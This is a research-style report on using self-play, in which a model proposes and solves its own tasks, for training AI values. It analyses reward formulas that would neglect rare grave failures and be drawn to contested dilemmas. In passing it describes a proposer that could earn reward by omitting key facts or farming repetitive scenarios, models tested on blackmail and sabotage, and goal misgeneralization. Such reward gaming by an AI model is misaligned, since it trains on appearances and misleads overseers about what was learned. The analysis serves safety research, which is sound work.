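# Which moral problems a model would set itself if it wrote its own value training

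## How a model that sets its own problems could be used to train values

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn first by imitating text and then by practice. During practice, developers give the model tasks, score its answers, and adjust it to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. People have usually written or collected these tasks, but in self-play training the model invents them itself and then attempts them. It earns reward both for solving tasks and for inventing ones it can learn from. Researchers have tried this mostly in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers.

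Developers also train models in how to weigh moral considerations and act on them, which this report calls "value training". Self-play could in principle be used for this too. The model would write moral dilemmas and answer them, so it would choose the cases that shaped its values. This raises the questions of which cases it would choose, whether they would include rare but serious situations, and whether it could get reward by writing cases that teach it nothing.

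Suppose a model writes down a standard case from ethics courses, which asks whether a doctor may kill one healthy person whose organs would save five patients who will die without transplants. The model then gets the case back in a fresh prompt and tries it eight times, answering no six times and yes twice. Something has to score these answers. If it accepts "no", training makes that answer more likely. Because some attempts were right and others wrong, the model also earns a reward for having written the case, which makes it more likely to write similar cases in the next batch. Some rounds later, all eight attempts answer no. By this measure the model has nothing left to learn from the case, so the reward for writing it falls to zero and the model has to write a different kind of case.

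### The loop in code

The practice stage is a form of reinforcement learning. The model generates an answer, a scorer returns a number, and an update to the model's parameters makes answers that scored above a baseline more likely and the rest less likely. Nobody has to write good answers for the model to copy, but the method still needs tasks and scores. In one common version, the scores come from a second model trained on people's preferences between answers. In another, called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program compares the answer with one known to be correct.

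Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, kept the checking program and removed the human-written tasks. A single language model plays two roles. As proposer it invents tasks, and as solver it attempts them. A Python interpreter acts as the verifier, meaning a program that checks answers mechanically. One round goes like this:

1. The proposer sees a few of its own earlier tasks and an instruction to produce something different. It writes a short program and an input for it.
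2. Python runs the program. The system drops the task if the program crashes, returns nothing or uses a package from a banned list. It also runs the program twice and drops it if the two outputs differ, because a program with random behaviour has no single right answer. If the task survives, the system records the output together with the program and the input.
3. The solver sees part of the task and has to supply the rest. It may get the program and the input and predict the output, or get the output and look for an input that produces it, or get some input-output pairs with a short description and write the program. It makes several attempts, so that the system can estimate its success rate.
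4. Python marks each attempt right or wrong by comparing outputs. A predicted output has to match the recorded one, and an input or a program from the solver has to produce the recorded output when Python runs it. The solver earns reward for right attempts. The proposer earns a learnability reward, which is zero if the solver always or never succeeds and positive in between.
5. One update adjusts the model in both roles. It compares each score only with others from the same role and the same type of task, so a proposal competes with proposals and an answer with answers.

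The proposer writes a program and an input, and the interpreter runs the program to get the output. The task is therefore labelled correctly even if the proposer would have predicted the wrong output.

Zhao and colleagues started the system with a single example, a program that returns its input unchanged. A 7-billion-parameter model already specialised for code then improved from an average of 23.9 to 39.1 on mathematics benchmarks and from 56.6 to 61.6 on coding benchmarks. Its combined average was 1.8 points above that of the best comparable model trained on human-curated problems. "Zero data" refers only to the practice stage, since the starting model had already been trained on ordinary text. A version built on Meta's Llama-3.1-8B occasionally produced chains of thought that Zhao and colleagues found concerning enough to call for safety-aware training.

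### Models already write moral training cases

Part of a moral version already exists. The large developers publish principles for their models. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* describes the values the company intends Claude to have and, by the company's account, plays a crucial role in training. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, from October 2026, reorganises that company's equivalent document around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and harm minimization. Principles this general need cases to go with them, and language models now write many of those cases.

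*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic trains values using problems that Claude helps write. The team divides the constitution into sections and generates scenarios in which a user wants advice on a difficult, moderately high-stakes problem. Claude drafts the user's message and revises it. It then answers under an extra instruction to follow the constitution, and rewrites the answer while shown the relevant section. The team mostly trained the model to imitate the finished conversations, but reports similar effects from using such prompt sets in reinforcement learning.

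Their results suggest that the choice of training cases matters a great deal. The team tested models in scenarios that tempt an AI to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. Training on about 3 million tokens (word fragments) of advice conversations improved behaviour in those tests as much as training on about 85 million tokens of scenarios built to resemble them. Models trained on the advice data also did better on a broader assessment of misconduct. The cases that looked most relevant were not the best to train on, a problem that a proposer choosing its own cases would also face.

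In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI use reinforcement learning throughout. They give a language model one of fifteen traits, such as truthfulness or planning for what could go wrong, and one of twelve domains, such as health or engineering, and have it write a situation with competing values or conflicting interests. Each situation comes with its own grading criteria. In one, a manager with a VIP tour in 50 minutes wants brighter status lights on 620 warehouse robots, most of them mid-task, and the change requires new firmware. The criteria reward the lowest-risk workable plan, with rollback ready and the remaining risk stated plainly. A model with 5% of its training on such material outperformed an equal-compute baseline on 44 of 53 independent tests of alignment and benefit.

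In both pipelines, the cases come from a list that people drew up, with sections of a constitution in one and traits and domains in the other. Neither description mentions rewarding the generating model for how much the trained model learned. Adding such a reward would turn the generator into a proposer. This looks like a modest engineering change, but the reward would then determine which parts of the list the generator writes cases about, and whether it writes any about things outside the list.

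### Nothing to run

No existing program can settle whether the doctor may kill the healthy person. *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (Yu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) surveys self-play research by subject and finds it concentrated where a program can check the answers. In code, the system can also use the solver's success rate to judge how hard a task is. Without an observable measure of success, a proposer can't estimate what the solver is ready for, and its tasks may swing between trivial ones and ones so hard that the training signal is mostly noise. The paper's examples are creative writing and scientific hypotheses, but the problem applies to ethics too, perhaps more strongly. Six noes and two yeses give the same success rate whether the solver is unreliable on an easy case or the case is a contested dilemma, one on which careful judges still disagree once they have settled the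 facts.

Something else therefore has to say which answers count, and researchers have tried three substitutes.

The first is a judge, a model that reads an answer and grades it. *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (2025) sets up a challenger and a solver much as Absolute Zero does, but it scores answers with a reward function and adds a self-reward, a grade from the model itself. A judge can grade anything, including dilemmas, but it lacks the interpreter's independence because its grades are only as good as its training.

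A majority vote needs no outside grader. The system treats the answer that most of the solver's attempts agree on as correct, and this answer is called a pseudo-label. In the transplant case, the two yeses would count as errors because they were in the minority. *KnowRL* (2025) rewards agreement in a related way. A model makes up tasks that it considers feasible or infeasible for itself, judges each one several times, and gets a higher reward the more consistent its judgments are. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei, 2026) applies the idea to moral questions, without self-play. Because correct labels are hard to build when moral frameworks are plural and bias is pervasive, it uses an algorithm to search for the set of labels that a model finds most coherent as a whole. Those labels outperformed the pretrained and chatbot baselines tested.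 This is decent evidence that models have absorbed a good deal of ordinary moral judgment, but it is weaker support for a training loop, because neither a vote nor a coherence search can detect an error that the model makes consistently.

Developers can also fix the principles in advance. *MoralReason* trains language-model agents by reinforcement learning, rewarding actions according to a chosen moral framework. The agent trained on utilitarianism came close to the maximum utilitarian score on dilemmas it had not seen, so the method works in the sense that the model learns to follow the framework. But whoever chooses the framework has settled the moral question before training starts. In the transplant case, a scorer that simply counts lives would accept "yes", while one built on a duty not to kill would accept "no". If the principles are as broad as those in a constitution, a judge still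 has to decide whether a given answer complies.

A program can check whether a proposed dilemma is a real one. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) used a language model to extract conflicts of duty from four classical works and write each as logical constraints representing a premise and two duties. Z3, a constraint solver, then tested whether the premise was compatible with either duty alone but not with both together. Of 185 candidates, 156 passed. This step corresponds to Python rejecting a program that crashes, and it doesn't determine which duty should win. Since a language model wrote the constraints, they may also not match the original story, and the solver can't detect that.

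### The one design for a moral version

The closest thing to a blueprint is *Moral-Absolute-Zero Reasoner (MAZR)*, a 2025 proposal by a single author on a personal website. It keeps Absolute Zero's architecture but replaces the Python interpreter with a set of moral checks. It reports no results, and as of December 2026 no later implementation has turned up.

Each task in this design consists of a short scenario, a pointed question about it, and a reference answer. The proposal illustrates this with the transplant case, where the reference answer is that the doctor should not kill one person to save five, because doing so violates that person's rights. The loop starts from a few classic thought experiments, such as the trolley problem and the murderer at the door who asks where your friend is hiding. After that, the proposer writes every part of each task, including the reference answer.

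The system first checks each answer against hard rules, using keyword matching or a simple classifier to detect content such as hate speech and advocacy of violence. An answer that breaks a rule gets no reward. The system also discards any proposed scenario that contains forbidden content, so a filter meant to prevent harmful output could remove some of the most serious cases.

Answers that pass go to a preference model, a small frozen model that scores their moral acceptability from 0 to 1. Its training data would combine existing collections of human moral judgments with verdicts from a stronger language model applying a short written constitution. The solver's reward is the preference model's score for its answer. The proposer's reward is the preference model's score for the reference answer, multiplied by a learnability term that is highest when the solver succeeds about half the time.

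If the preference model's score is inconclusive (between 0.3 and 0.7, for example), or if the solver's answer contradicts the reference answer, two copies of the solver argue opposite sides. An arbiter, possibly the same model with a different prompt, uses the constitution to pick the winner, and the winning answer is then scored. In the transplant case, each of the two attempts that said yes would trigger a debate.

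The plan includes measures against some of these problems, such as regular human review of the generated dilemmas and monitoring for reward farming through repetitive scenarios. The first phase would use toy logic puzzles with explicit moral rules, so that a theorem checker can verify the answers. The plan also includes a comparison run without the learnability term, which would be informative if carried out. The work would start with a 7-billion-parameter model and cost an estimated $300,000 over two years.

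The design has two gaps that matter more than its cost. First, it doesn't define success. The preference model returns a graded score, but the learnability term is calculated from the rate of correct answers, and the design doesn't specify whether a correct answer is one that agrees with the reference answer or one that scores above some threshold. Second, if correct means agreeing with the reference answer, the proposer writes both the problems and the answers used to grade them. In Absolute Zero, by contrast, the interpreter computes the outputs used to mark every answer.

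The other gap is in how the system would estimate difficulty. Absolute Zero has the solver try each new task several times. The moral version would instead use statistics on how often the solver has answered *similar* dilemmas correctly. That would work for the hundredth variation on the trolley problem, but there are no statistics for a kind of case that has never come up before, and the system needs such cases to cover rare situations. The seeds may make this worse. Yu and colleagues found that starting examples make a proposer's output more like them, and that a proposer working outward from single examples adds little diversity to the starting pool. They tested general instructions, so applying their findings to trolley problems is an inference.

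### Evidence that can stand in for the experiment

Without a run of this design or another like it, expectations about moral self-play have to rest on other work:

- The reward formulas. Anyone can put a solver's success rate on a dilemma into the published formulas and calculate what the proposer would earn. The result is exact, but it describes what the reward favours, and a real proposer may be slow to find it.
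- Simulated worlds such as mazes, where researchers have trained proposers to build levels for an agent. The worlds are simple enough to count the situations that never came up.
- Self-play in mathematics and code. This is where language models have actually worked as proposers under training, with mostly reliable scoring.
- Self-play outside ethics in which a judge or a majority vote does the scoring. The subject differs, but the weakness in the scoring is the one a moral loop would have.
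- Dilemmas that language models write on request. No reward is involved, so they indicate where a proposer would start and not where training would take it.
- Training on moral and safety behaviour, including runs in which one model writes attacks or hard cases for another. The subject matter is right, though people usually fix the range of cases beforehand.

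## What the reward formulas favour when the task is a dilemma

In the published designs, the proposer's reward depends mainly on how often the solver succeeds at a task. We can therefore calculate the reward for a given dilemma, but any claim about how a moral curriculum would develop from there is a prediction.

### Two formulas and a table

Absolute Zero's solver attempts each new task eight times. The proposer's reward is 1 minus the success rate, or zero if all eight attempts succeed or all eight fail. Zhao and colleagues argue that the solver learns most from tasks it occasionally gets right. In the transplant case, with six acceptable answers out of eight, the reward would be 0.25.

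Eight attempts are a small sample, so the same dilemma can earn different amounts on different occasions. Over a training run the average matters more. Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, and that the solver makes n attempts. Without the exception for extremes, the average reward would be 1 − p. The exception makes no difference when every attempt succeeds, because the reward is then zero anyway. It matters only when every attempt fails. This happens with probability (1 − p)^n, and the proposer would otherwise have earned the full reward of 1. The average reward is therefore

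1 − p − (1 − p)^n

The proposer's average reward is highest when (1 − p)^(n − 1) = 1/n, where p is the solver's chance of success on each of n attempts. With eight attempts, this happens at p = 0.26, and the average reward is 0.65, compared with 0.50 for an even split. The best value of p falls as the number of attempts rises, reaching about 0.06 with 64 attempts. The paper describes the tasks with the highest reward as moderately difficult, but with eight attempts the formula most rewards tasks that the solver gets wrong about three times in four.

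In code, a success rate of 26% means that the task is hard, because the interpreter marks the answers reliably. With a judge model, the same rate could also mean that the solver usually answers well but the judge usually disagrees. Both kinds of dilemma would receive a reward of 0.65.

*R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) is a version that needs no verifier. It trains a proposer and a solver on mathematics questions and treats the solver's most common answer as correct. The proposer's reward is 1 − 2|s − 1/2|, where s is the share of the solver's attempts that gave that answer. *R-Diverse* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) writes the reward as min(s, 1 − s), which is half as large but has the same shape. If a dilemma allows only yes or no, s can't fall below one half, so the *R-Diverse* formula gives the share of attempts that chose the less common answer. Both formulas are highest at an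 exact tie. *R-Zero* also lowers the reward for questions worded like others in the same batch. Huang and colleagues note that their method relies on answers that are objectively right or wrong, so applying it to dilemmas goes beyond what they claim for it.

The table gives average rewards for yes/no dilemmas with eight attempts each, using the smaller version of the R-Zero formula and leaving out the repetition penalty. For Absolute Zero, p is the chance that an attempt counts as a success. For R-Zero, p is the chance that the solver gives one particular answer (either one, by symmetry).

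| Dilemma | p | Absolute Zero | R-Zero |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Consensus case, always answered acceptably | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Grave case, failed once in 1,000 attempts | 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Transplant case, answered "no" three times in four | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Even split | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| Case failed about three times in four | 0.26 | 0.65 | 0.25 |
| Case always answered unacceptably | 0 | 0 | 0 |

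A dilemma whose two answers are equally likely earns only 0.36 under R-Zero, because eight attempts seldom divide exactly four to four and any imbalance lowers the reward.

The zero for consensus cases is intended. *Moral-Absolute-Zero Reasoner (MAZR)* gives "Is stealing bad?" as an example of a question that should stop earning a reward once the solver answers it consistently. The zero in the last row is more worrying, because the proposer gets no reward for discovering that the solver gives the same terrible answer every time. Under R-Zero, such a case is indistinguishable from one the solver has mastered.

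How closely a real proposer would follow these numbers is uncertain. When Zhao and colleagues left the proposer untrained and only prompted it for tasks, the solver's average score dropped from 46.8 to 45.4. In R-Zero, the same change lowered mathematics scores by between 1.5 and 5 points, depending on the starting model. These scores measure the solver, not the tasks, but they suggest that rewarding the proposer has a real and fairly modest effect.

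### Rare failures and rare situations

For the grave case, suppose a man asks the solver to help him find his former wife, and the details make it clear that she is hiding because he tried to kill her. The solver refuses 999 times in 1,000 and helps him once. The right answer is not in dispute, and a single failure could get her killed.

Eight attempts have a 0.8% chance of including that failure. When they do, the proposer gets a reward of 0.125, because one attempt in eight was wrong. Otherwise it gets nothing. The even split gives an average reward about 500 times as large.

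The solver would need about 3,000 attempts to have a 95% chance of showing the failure at least once (0.999^N is at most 0.05 when N is about 3,000), so the proposer would have to submit the same case roughly 375 times. Training compares each proposal with others and makes a proposal less likely if it earns nothing in a batch where most earn something. The proposer would therefore probably stop writing the case long before the solver failed it.

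R-Zero also filters the proposed tasks before they enter the solver's training data. It keeps a question only if between three and seven of ten answers match the majority. The filter is partly a quality check, since very low agreement often means the question is ambiguous or badly posed. On a yes/no dilemma, however, the majority always has at least five answers, so the lower limit would never remove anything. The upper limit would remove every dilemma on which eight or more answers agree. The grave case would pass the filter about once in eight million tries, while evenly split dilemmas would usually pass.

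Neither formula contains a term for the stakes, meaning how bad a wrong answer would be. The omission is common. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (Yu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) lists the proposer rewards of four systems, including Absolute Zero and R-Zero. The third, Self-Questioning Language Models, combines a reward like Absolute Zero's with majority voting. The fourth, SPICE, draws its questions from documents and sets a target of 0.25 for the variance among the answers, which is the variance of an even split if answers count as 0 or 1. None of the four rewards would change if the solver's mistake killed someone. This hardly matters in mathematics, where one wrong answer is about as harmless as another.

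Multiplying the reward by a measure of stakes would only partly help. The grave case would need a weight of about 500 for its average reward to match that of the even split. Even then, 124 proposals in 125 would earn nothing, because their reward is zero before weighting.

A rare failure is different from a rare situation. The request to find the former wife may be a fairly common kind of request that the solver almost always handles well. A rare situation seldom comes up. Suppose a research station is cut off for the winter, its crew asks a model to ration a scarce drug, and one of the sick wrote the rationing rules. If the solver has never practised on anything similar, its answers might well split five to three. Under Absolute Zero the proposer would then earn 0.375 or 0.625, depending on which answer the judge accepts, and would become more likely to write such cases.

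So the formulas don't discourage rare situations. But a proposer can earn a reward only for a case it has written. The first experiment planned in Moral-Absolute-Zero would run for about 200,000 self-play steps. If each step produced one dilemma, and the proposer began with a one-in-100,000 chance of writing this kind, the run would contain about two of them, with a 14% chance of none. If those two earned high rewards, they might be enough to make the proposer write more. But if the solver rarely failed them, they would almost certainly earn nothing.

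The two problems therefore need different remedies. Prompting a proposer for unusual settings could produce more rare situations, but it would not help expose a failure that occurs once in 1,000 attempts at a familiar case. To expose that failure, the solver needs far more attempts at the same case, or the proposer needs a way to find variations where failure is more likely.

### Contested dilemmas and a wavering judge

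Contested dilemmas have the opposite problem, because they may receive too much reward for too long. Suppose two patients need a hospital's only ventilator. One is younger and the other arrived first. Careful judges who know all the medical facts may still disagree. Now suppose the judge in the training loop is a language model with no stable view, and it accepts half of all answers, whichever patient they favour.

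Each attempt then succeeds with probability 0.5 regardless of what the solver writes, and the proposer earns 0.50 on average. Since neither choice scores better, the updates push the solver in no consistent direction. It may drift toward one of the patients by chance, but practice can't reduce the proposer's average reward because the split in scores comes from the judge.

A dilemma that the solver can learn might also start with a reward of 0.5. Once the solver gets it right 95% of the time, the reward drops to 0.05, while the ventilator case still earns 0.50. As training continued, the reward for learnable dilemmas would keep falling but the reward for contested ones would not, so the proposer's output would probably fill up with questions that the judge can't decide. These would rate as ideal training material by the system's measure, but the solver would learn nothing from them.

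The proposer can also earn rewards with a less erratic judge. If the judge accepts the better answer with probability a, the solver can learn to give that answer every time, but its success rate will not rise above a. The proposer still earns 1 − a − (1 − a)^n, although the solver has nothing left to learn from the dilemma. This reward is 0.40 when a is 60% and 0.10 when a is 90%. Even 0.10 is a hundred times what the proposer earns for the grave case, so small inconsistencies in the judge could earn the proposer more than rare failures in the solver.

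A developer can remove some of this noise by making the judge give identical texts identical grades. But the solver words its answers differently each time, so some of the split will return if the grade depends on the wording. Absolute Zero runs each program twice, and the moral counterpart would be to grade each answer twice and drop the dilemma if the grades differ. With the coin-tossing judge, the two grades would match half the time, so half of these dilemmas would pass. More checks would catch more of them, but would also remove contested cases from the curriculum, and a model still has to handle those when users bring them. A reward based on regret, the gap between the best achievable score on a task and the solver's score, would in principle be zero for the ventilator case, since no answer does better than any other.

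### Contested dilemmas and majority votes

If the system uses pseudo-labels instead of a judge, contested dilemmas would eventually stop earning reward, but the solver would end up with a firm view that it had no good reason to adopt.

Suppose the solver favours the younger patient in 55% of its attempts. If that answer wins the vote, training makes it more likely, so it is more likely to win the next vote. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) proves that, in an idealised training process, the probability of giving an answer converges geometrically to 1 if that answer wins every vote and each update raises its share.

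Their proof uses the best case, in which one round of training multiplies the odds of the winning answer by e^(1/β), where β sets how strongly training holds the model close to its previous version. A real update multiplies the odds by less. If, for illustration, each round multiplied them by 1.5, the solver's preference for the younger patient would rise from 55% to 65%, 73% and 80% over the first three rounds, and would pass 99% after eleven. The R-Zero reward shrinks as the minority answer becomes rarer, so by then the proposer would earn about 0.01 for the case and would already be proposing other problems.

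The assumption that the same answer wins every vote holds when the solver makes enough attempts, but eight are far too few for a 55 to 45 preference. The younger patient would win the first vote 48% of the time, lose it 26% of the time, and tie in the remaining 26%. It would take about 270 attempts for the favoured answer to win 95% of votes. If the winner's odds grow by half each round and ties change nothing, the answer that started at 45% ends up near unanimity in about 28% of runs. The same training could therefore lead two identical models to give opposite answers almost every time.

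*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates two sources of error in such votes. The model's most probable answer may be wrong, or a different answer may happen to win in a small sample. More attempts reduce the second kind of error exponentially but don't affect the first. A contested dilemma has no agreed answer to judge the majority against, so only the effect of chance clearly applies. More attempts would make the outcome reproducible, but they would not give the solver any better reason for going from 55% to 99%.

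There is some experimental support for the mechanism. The team that proved convergence also trained a model with 1.7 billion parameters on 25 mathematics problems, one at a time, rewarding it for confidence in its own output instead of agreement with a vote. In 22 cases, training only strengthened the answer the model already preferred, whether right or wrong. Two of the other three went from wrong to right and one from right to wrong. In that last case, the attempt with the highest reward had alternated between right and wrong during training, roughly as one would expect from a near-even split. Still, a larger model might respond differently, especially to a dilemma instead of a mathematics problem.

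The effects may also spread to other questions. In another test, the researchers trained the model separately on six problems for which the highest-reward attempt was mostly wrong. Its answers to two problems outside the training set still changed from wrong to right, presumably because it already leaned toward the right answers there. With dilemmas, settling the ventilator case could likewise harden the solver's views on age, queues or medical need in other cases, without anyone having decided that it should.

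*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same feedback loop in mathematics, where a popular wrong answer gains votes and the label becomes "even more confidently wrong". Its remedy is to give more weight to answers that a tool has verified, but no tool can verify an answer to the ventilator case. The outcome also wouldn't look like a failure to anyone monitoring the run, because a model that had properly mastered the dilemma would give eight matching answers too.

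*What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) proposes a more cautious rule, which treats the most popular answer as correct only when the votes are sharply concentrated on it and it is well ahead of the alternatives. Under this rule, the system would not train the solver toward either patient. But the solver would remain split, so an R-Zero reward would continue to favour the proposer for posing the case. To solve both problems, the developer would also have to apply the rule to the proposer's reward, so that the proposer gets no reward for a dilemma without a usable label.

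Without such a rule, the majority-vote version would probably produce a more varied curriculum than the wavering judge, since each contested dilemma soon stops earning the proposer much reward. But because even splits earn the most, the proposer would keep looking for questions on which the solver is undecided, and training would keep settling them, partly by chance.

### The reward in the moral design

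*Moral-Absolute-Zero Reasoner (MAZR)* multiplies three terms to get the proposer's reward:

rule check × approval of the reference answer × learnability

The rule check is 0 or 1, and the preference model's approval and learnability are each at most 1. Their product cannot exceed the smallest of the three, so a dilemma must score well on all of them to earn a high reward.

The rule check covers scenarios as well as answers, so it is likely to remove many of the gravest cases. Its keyword search can't distinguish a story about a massacre from an argument for one. It might discard a case about a soldier ordered to shoot prisoners, or one about a teenager who tells a friend about a suicide plan. It might also discard the design's own examples, such as the trolley problem, because they involve killing. A developer would have to loosen the check to let these cases through, and the proposal gives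 no rule for how far. Any scenario the check still caught would earn no reward, so the proposer would learn to avoid similar subjects.

The approval term is sensibly meant to stop the proposer from pairing its dilemmas with terrible answers, but it also lowers the reward for dilemmas that have no good answer. The preference model would learn from examples labelled clearly good, borderline or clearly bad, and either choice in the ventilator case would probably be rated borderline. If the score is 0.5, the proposer can earn at most 0.5, however instructive the case is. A story about someone tempted to keep a lost wallet has an answer that might score 0.95, so at the same level of difficulty it would earn nearly twice as much. The proposer would therefore tend to write cases with a reassuring way out, such as telling the truth or asking for help. The suggested prompt adds to this tendency by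 requesting a scenario "neither too easy nor too impossible to decide".

This gives the design some protection against filling up with contested dilemmas, though probably only for a time. The proposal requires only that learnability peak at about 50% success, and 4p(1 − p), where p is the solver's success rate, has that shape. With that curve, the reward for the wallet story starts at 0.95 and falls below 0.5 once the solver succeeds more than about 84% of the time. If the ventilator case still splits the solver's results evenly, it then gets the higher reward.

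Whether it stays split depends largely on the debate the design uses to settle disagreements. An arbiter that wavers would keep it split, much as the wavering judge does, while a consistent one would settle it. A small but steady difference in the preference model's scores would also settle it, because training favours whichever answer scores higher, even if the scores are 0.52 and 0.48. The solver could end up certain about a question on which its own judge was nearly neutral. This would be less arbitrary than the outcome of a vote, since the same preference model should keep favouring the same answer, but the certainty would be just as unjustified.

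The design also creates an odd incentive because the same model is both proposer and solver. To earn the full reward as proposer, it has to write a reference answer that the preference model scores highly, then fail to do as well about half the time as solver, when it is given only the question. A really difficult case would achieve this, but so would a case that omits a fact on which the reference answer depends. For example, if the reference answer relies on the younger patient having only weeks to live and the scenario leaves this out, the solver's answers may split for reasons unrelated to its values.

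For the man looking for his former wife, the reference answer would be a refusal with an approval score close to 1. The filter might reject the case because it mentions attempted murder, and the proposer would then get no reward. Otherwise, learnability on the same assumed curve would be 4 × 0.999 × 0.001, or about 0.004. The plan's pooling of results from similar dilemmas could reveal the failure much sooner than eight attempts at a single case would, but the proposer would still have almost no reason to write another case like it.

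## Simulated worlds: contested cases that trap a proposer, rare cases it finds

Researchers who train agents to play simple games worked on the proposer's problem for years before language models took on the role. In unsupervised environment design, an agent practises on levels of a game, such as mazes with different walls and goals. A second program, usually called the adversary, acts as the proposer by choosing the levels. The games have no moral content, but they are useful because they are small enough for researchers to calculate the best possible score on a level and count how often the proposer picked each kind, neither of which anyone can do with dilemmas.

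### Rewarding a proposer for regret

The proposer's usual reward in this work is regret, the best achievable score on a level minus the agent's score. The proposer gets no reward for levels the agent has mastered, or for impossible levels, which even the best possible agent fails.

Suppose a mouse can turn left or right at a junction, in a game with two levels:

| | Score on level A | Score on level B | Worst score | Worst regret |
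| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best achievable | 1 | 10 | | |
| Always turn left | 1 | 2 | 1 | 8 |
| Always turn right | 0 | 10 | 0 | 1 |

The minimax regret rule chooses the policy with the smallest worst-case regret. Turning left can fall 8 points short of the best available score, while turning right never falls more than 1 point short, so of these two the rule chooses turning right, even though turning left has the better worst score.

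A mouse that can see which level it is in turns left in A and right in B, and has no regret on either. If the levels look identical, the best it can do is turn left at random one time in nine, which gives an average regret of 8/9 of a point on each. Regret of this kind is irreducible, because practice can't give the mouse the information it lacks.

During training, the proposer tries to raise the agent's regret and the agent tries to lower it. If they reach an equilibrium, where neither can gain by changing its behaviour alone, the agent has a minimax regret policy. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) explains that, under certain conditions on the scoring, the agent can then solve every solvable level. But training may never reach equilibrium, and calculating regret requires the best possible score, which is unknown for most games. In *Emergent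 Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) therefore trained a second agent and used its lead over the first to estimate regret, a method they named PAIRED. Prioritized level replay, described in *PACE* (2026), needs no second agent. It stores levels the agent has already visited and replays those from which the agent seems likely to learn most.

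### When practice cannot reduce the regret

*Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) shows how irreducible regret can dominate a curriculum. One of its games mixes ordinary mazes with T-mazes, short corridors that end in a choice between left and right. The agent can't see the goal in a T-maze, so it has to guess. It scores 1 if it guesses correctly and −1 if it doesn't, which averages 0. The best achievable score is 1, because some policy happens to turn the correct way, so the regret is 1. The highest possible score in an ordinary maze is 0.9, so even an agent that never solves one has a regret of at most 0.9.

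The proposer therefore gets more reward from T-mazes, however badly the agent does in other mazes. At equilibrium, it picks each of the two T-mazes half the time and never picks an ordinary maze. The agent has met its guarantee, since no policy has a lower worst-case regret, but it may still be unable to solve an ordinary maze.

The experiments used a robust form of level replay, in which the agent trains only on stored high-regret levels. Beukman and colleagues gave the algorithm the exact regret, so poor estimates can't explain the results. Half of the randomly generated levels were T-mazes, but the agent was soon training on almost nothing else, and it did poorly on standard test mazes. In a second version, half of the levels blanked out the agent's view. Training again concentrated on those levels, although this agent still solved many test mazes.

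The lever game gives the clearest result. The agent must choose among 64 levers, scoring 1 for the correct one and −1 for any other. On some levels the game hides which lever is correct and multiplies the score by ten. Guessing on a hidden level averages about −9.7, and the best possible score is 10, so the irreducible regret is 19.7. An agent that gets every visible level wrong has a regret of only 2. Regret-based training almost never used the visible levels, and the agent failed them even though they showed the correct lever.

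The proposed remedy, an algorithm called ReMiDi, trains in stages, starting with ordinary regret-based training. It then fixes the agent's behaviour in every situation that can arise on the levels chosen so far, excludes levels that the agent can't tell apart from them, and starts a new proposer on the rest. Beukman and colleagues prove that each further stage leaves regret on the earlier levels unchanged and never raises the highest regret among the others. In the lever game, the agent trained with ReMiDi guessed as well as before on hidden levels and was always right on visible ones. In a test with four simulated robots, where some levels required an arbitrary action that the robot could not observe, average walking scores were between 193 and 344, compared with −50 to 126 under ordinary regret-based training.

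Beukman and colleagues designed these games to contain irreducible regret, but they note that such regret has not been a major problem in many earlier benchmarks. In some of those, one policy could do well on every level. In others, the regret estimates were too crude for the proposer to find the levels that would trap it. They expect the problem to grow as estimates improve and the worlds get more complex.

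Moral dilemmas look like such a world. Suppose two judges grade the case of the two patients and the single ventilator. One accepts only giving it to the younger patient, the other accepts only giving it to the patient who arrived first, and the system picks a judge at random after the solver has answered. If the system computes the best achievable score separately for each judge, that score is 1. The solver averages 0.5 whichever patient it picks, so its regret stays at 0.5 however long it trains. This is a T-maze with a hidden judge instead of a hidden goal. If the system instead uses the best *average* score across the two judges, no answer beats 0.5 and the regret is zero. The regret formula is the same in both versions, so whether the contested dilemma traps the proposer depends on how the system computes the best score.

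With the first method, the proposer would become trapped only after some training. It would start with cases that the solver always gets wrong, which have a regret of 1. Once the solver had learned to get those right, cases like the ventilator would earn the most reward. The proposer might then never pose a case that the solver still got wrong three times in ten, which has a regret of 0.3.

To escape this trap, ReMiDi suggests settling on some policy for the ventilator case, leaving it alone, and barring the proposer from cases that look the same. In mazes, a program can check this by comparing exactly what the agent sees. With text, an exact comparison would let the dilemma back in if the proposer replaced the ventilator with a dialysis machine, because the solver can tell the two texts apart. Someone would have to decide which cases count as the same dilemma, and a loose rule could exclude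 cases that differ in important ways.

### Rare levels that expose the wrong goal

A second set of experiments is much more encouraging. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, trained a simulated mouse to find cheese in a maze. If the cheese is nearly always in the top-left corner during training, the mouse may learn to run to the corner. It looks perfectly trained until the cheese is somewhere else and it still runs skilfully to the corner. This is goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal.

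They call a level "distinguishing" if a policy that is ideal for the wrong goal can do badly on the right one. A maze is usually distinguishing when the cheese is away from the corner, and never when it is in the corner. The case of the research station cut off for the winter could serve as a distinguishing level in value training. "Follow the written rules" and "treat the crew fairly" usually recommend the same action, but they may recommend different ones when one of the sick wrote the rules for rationing the drug.

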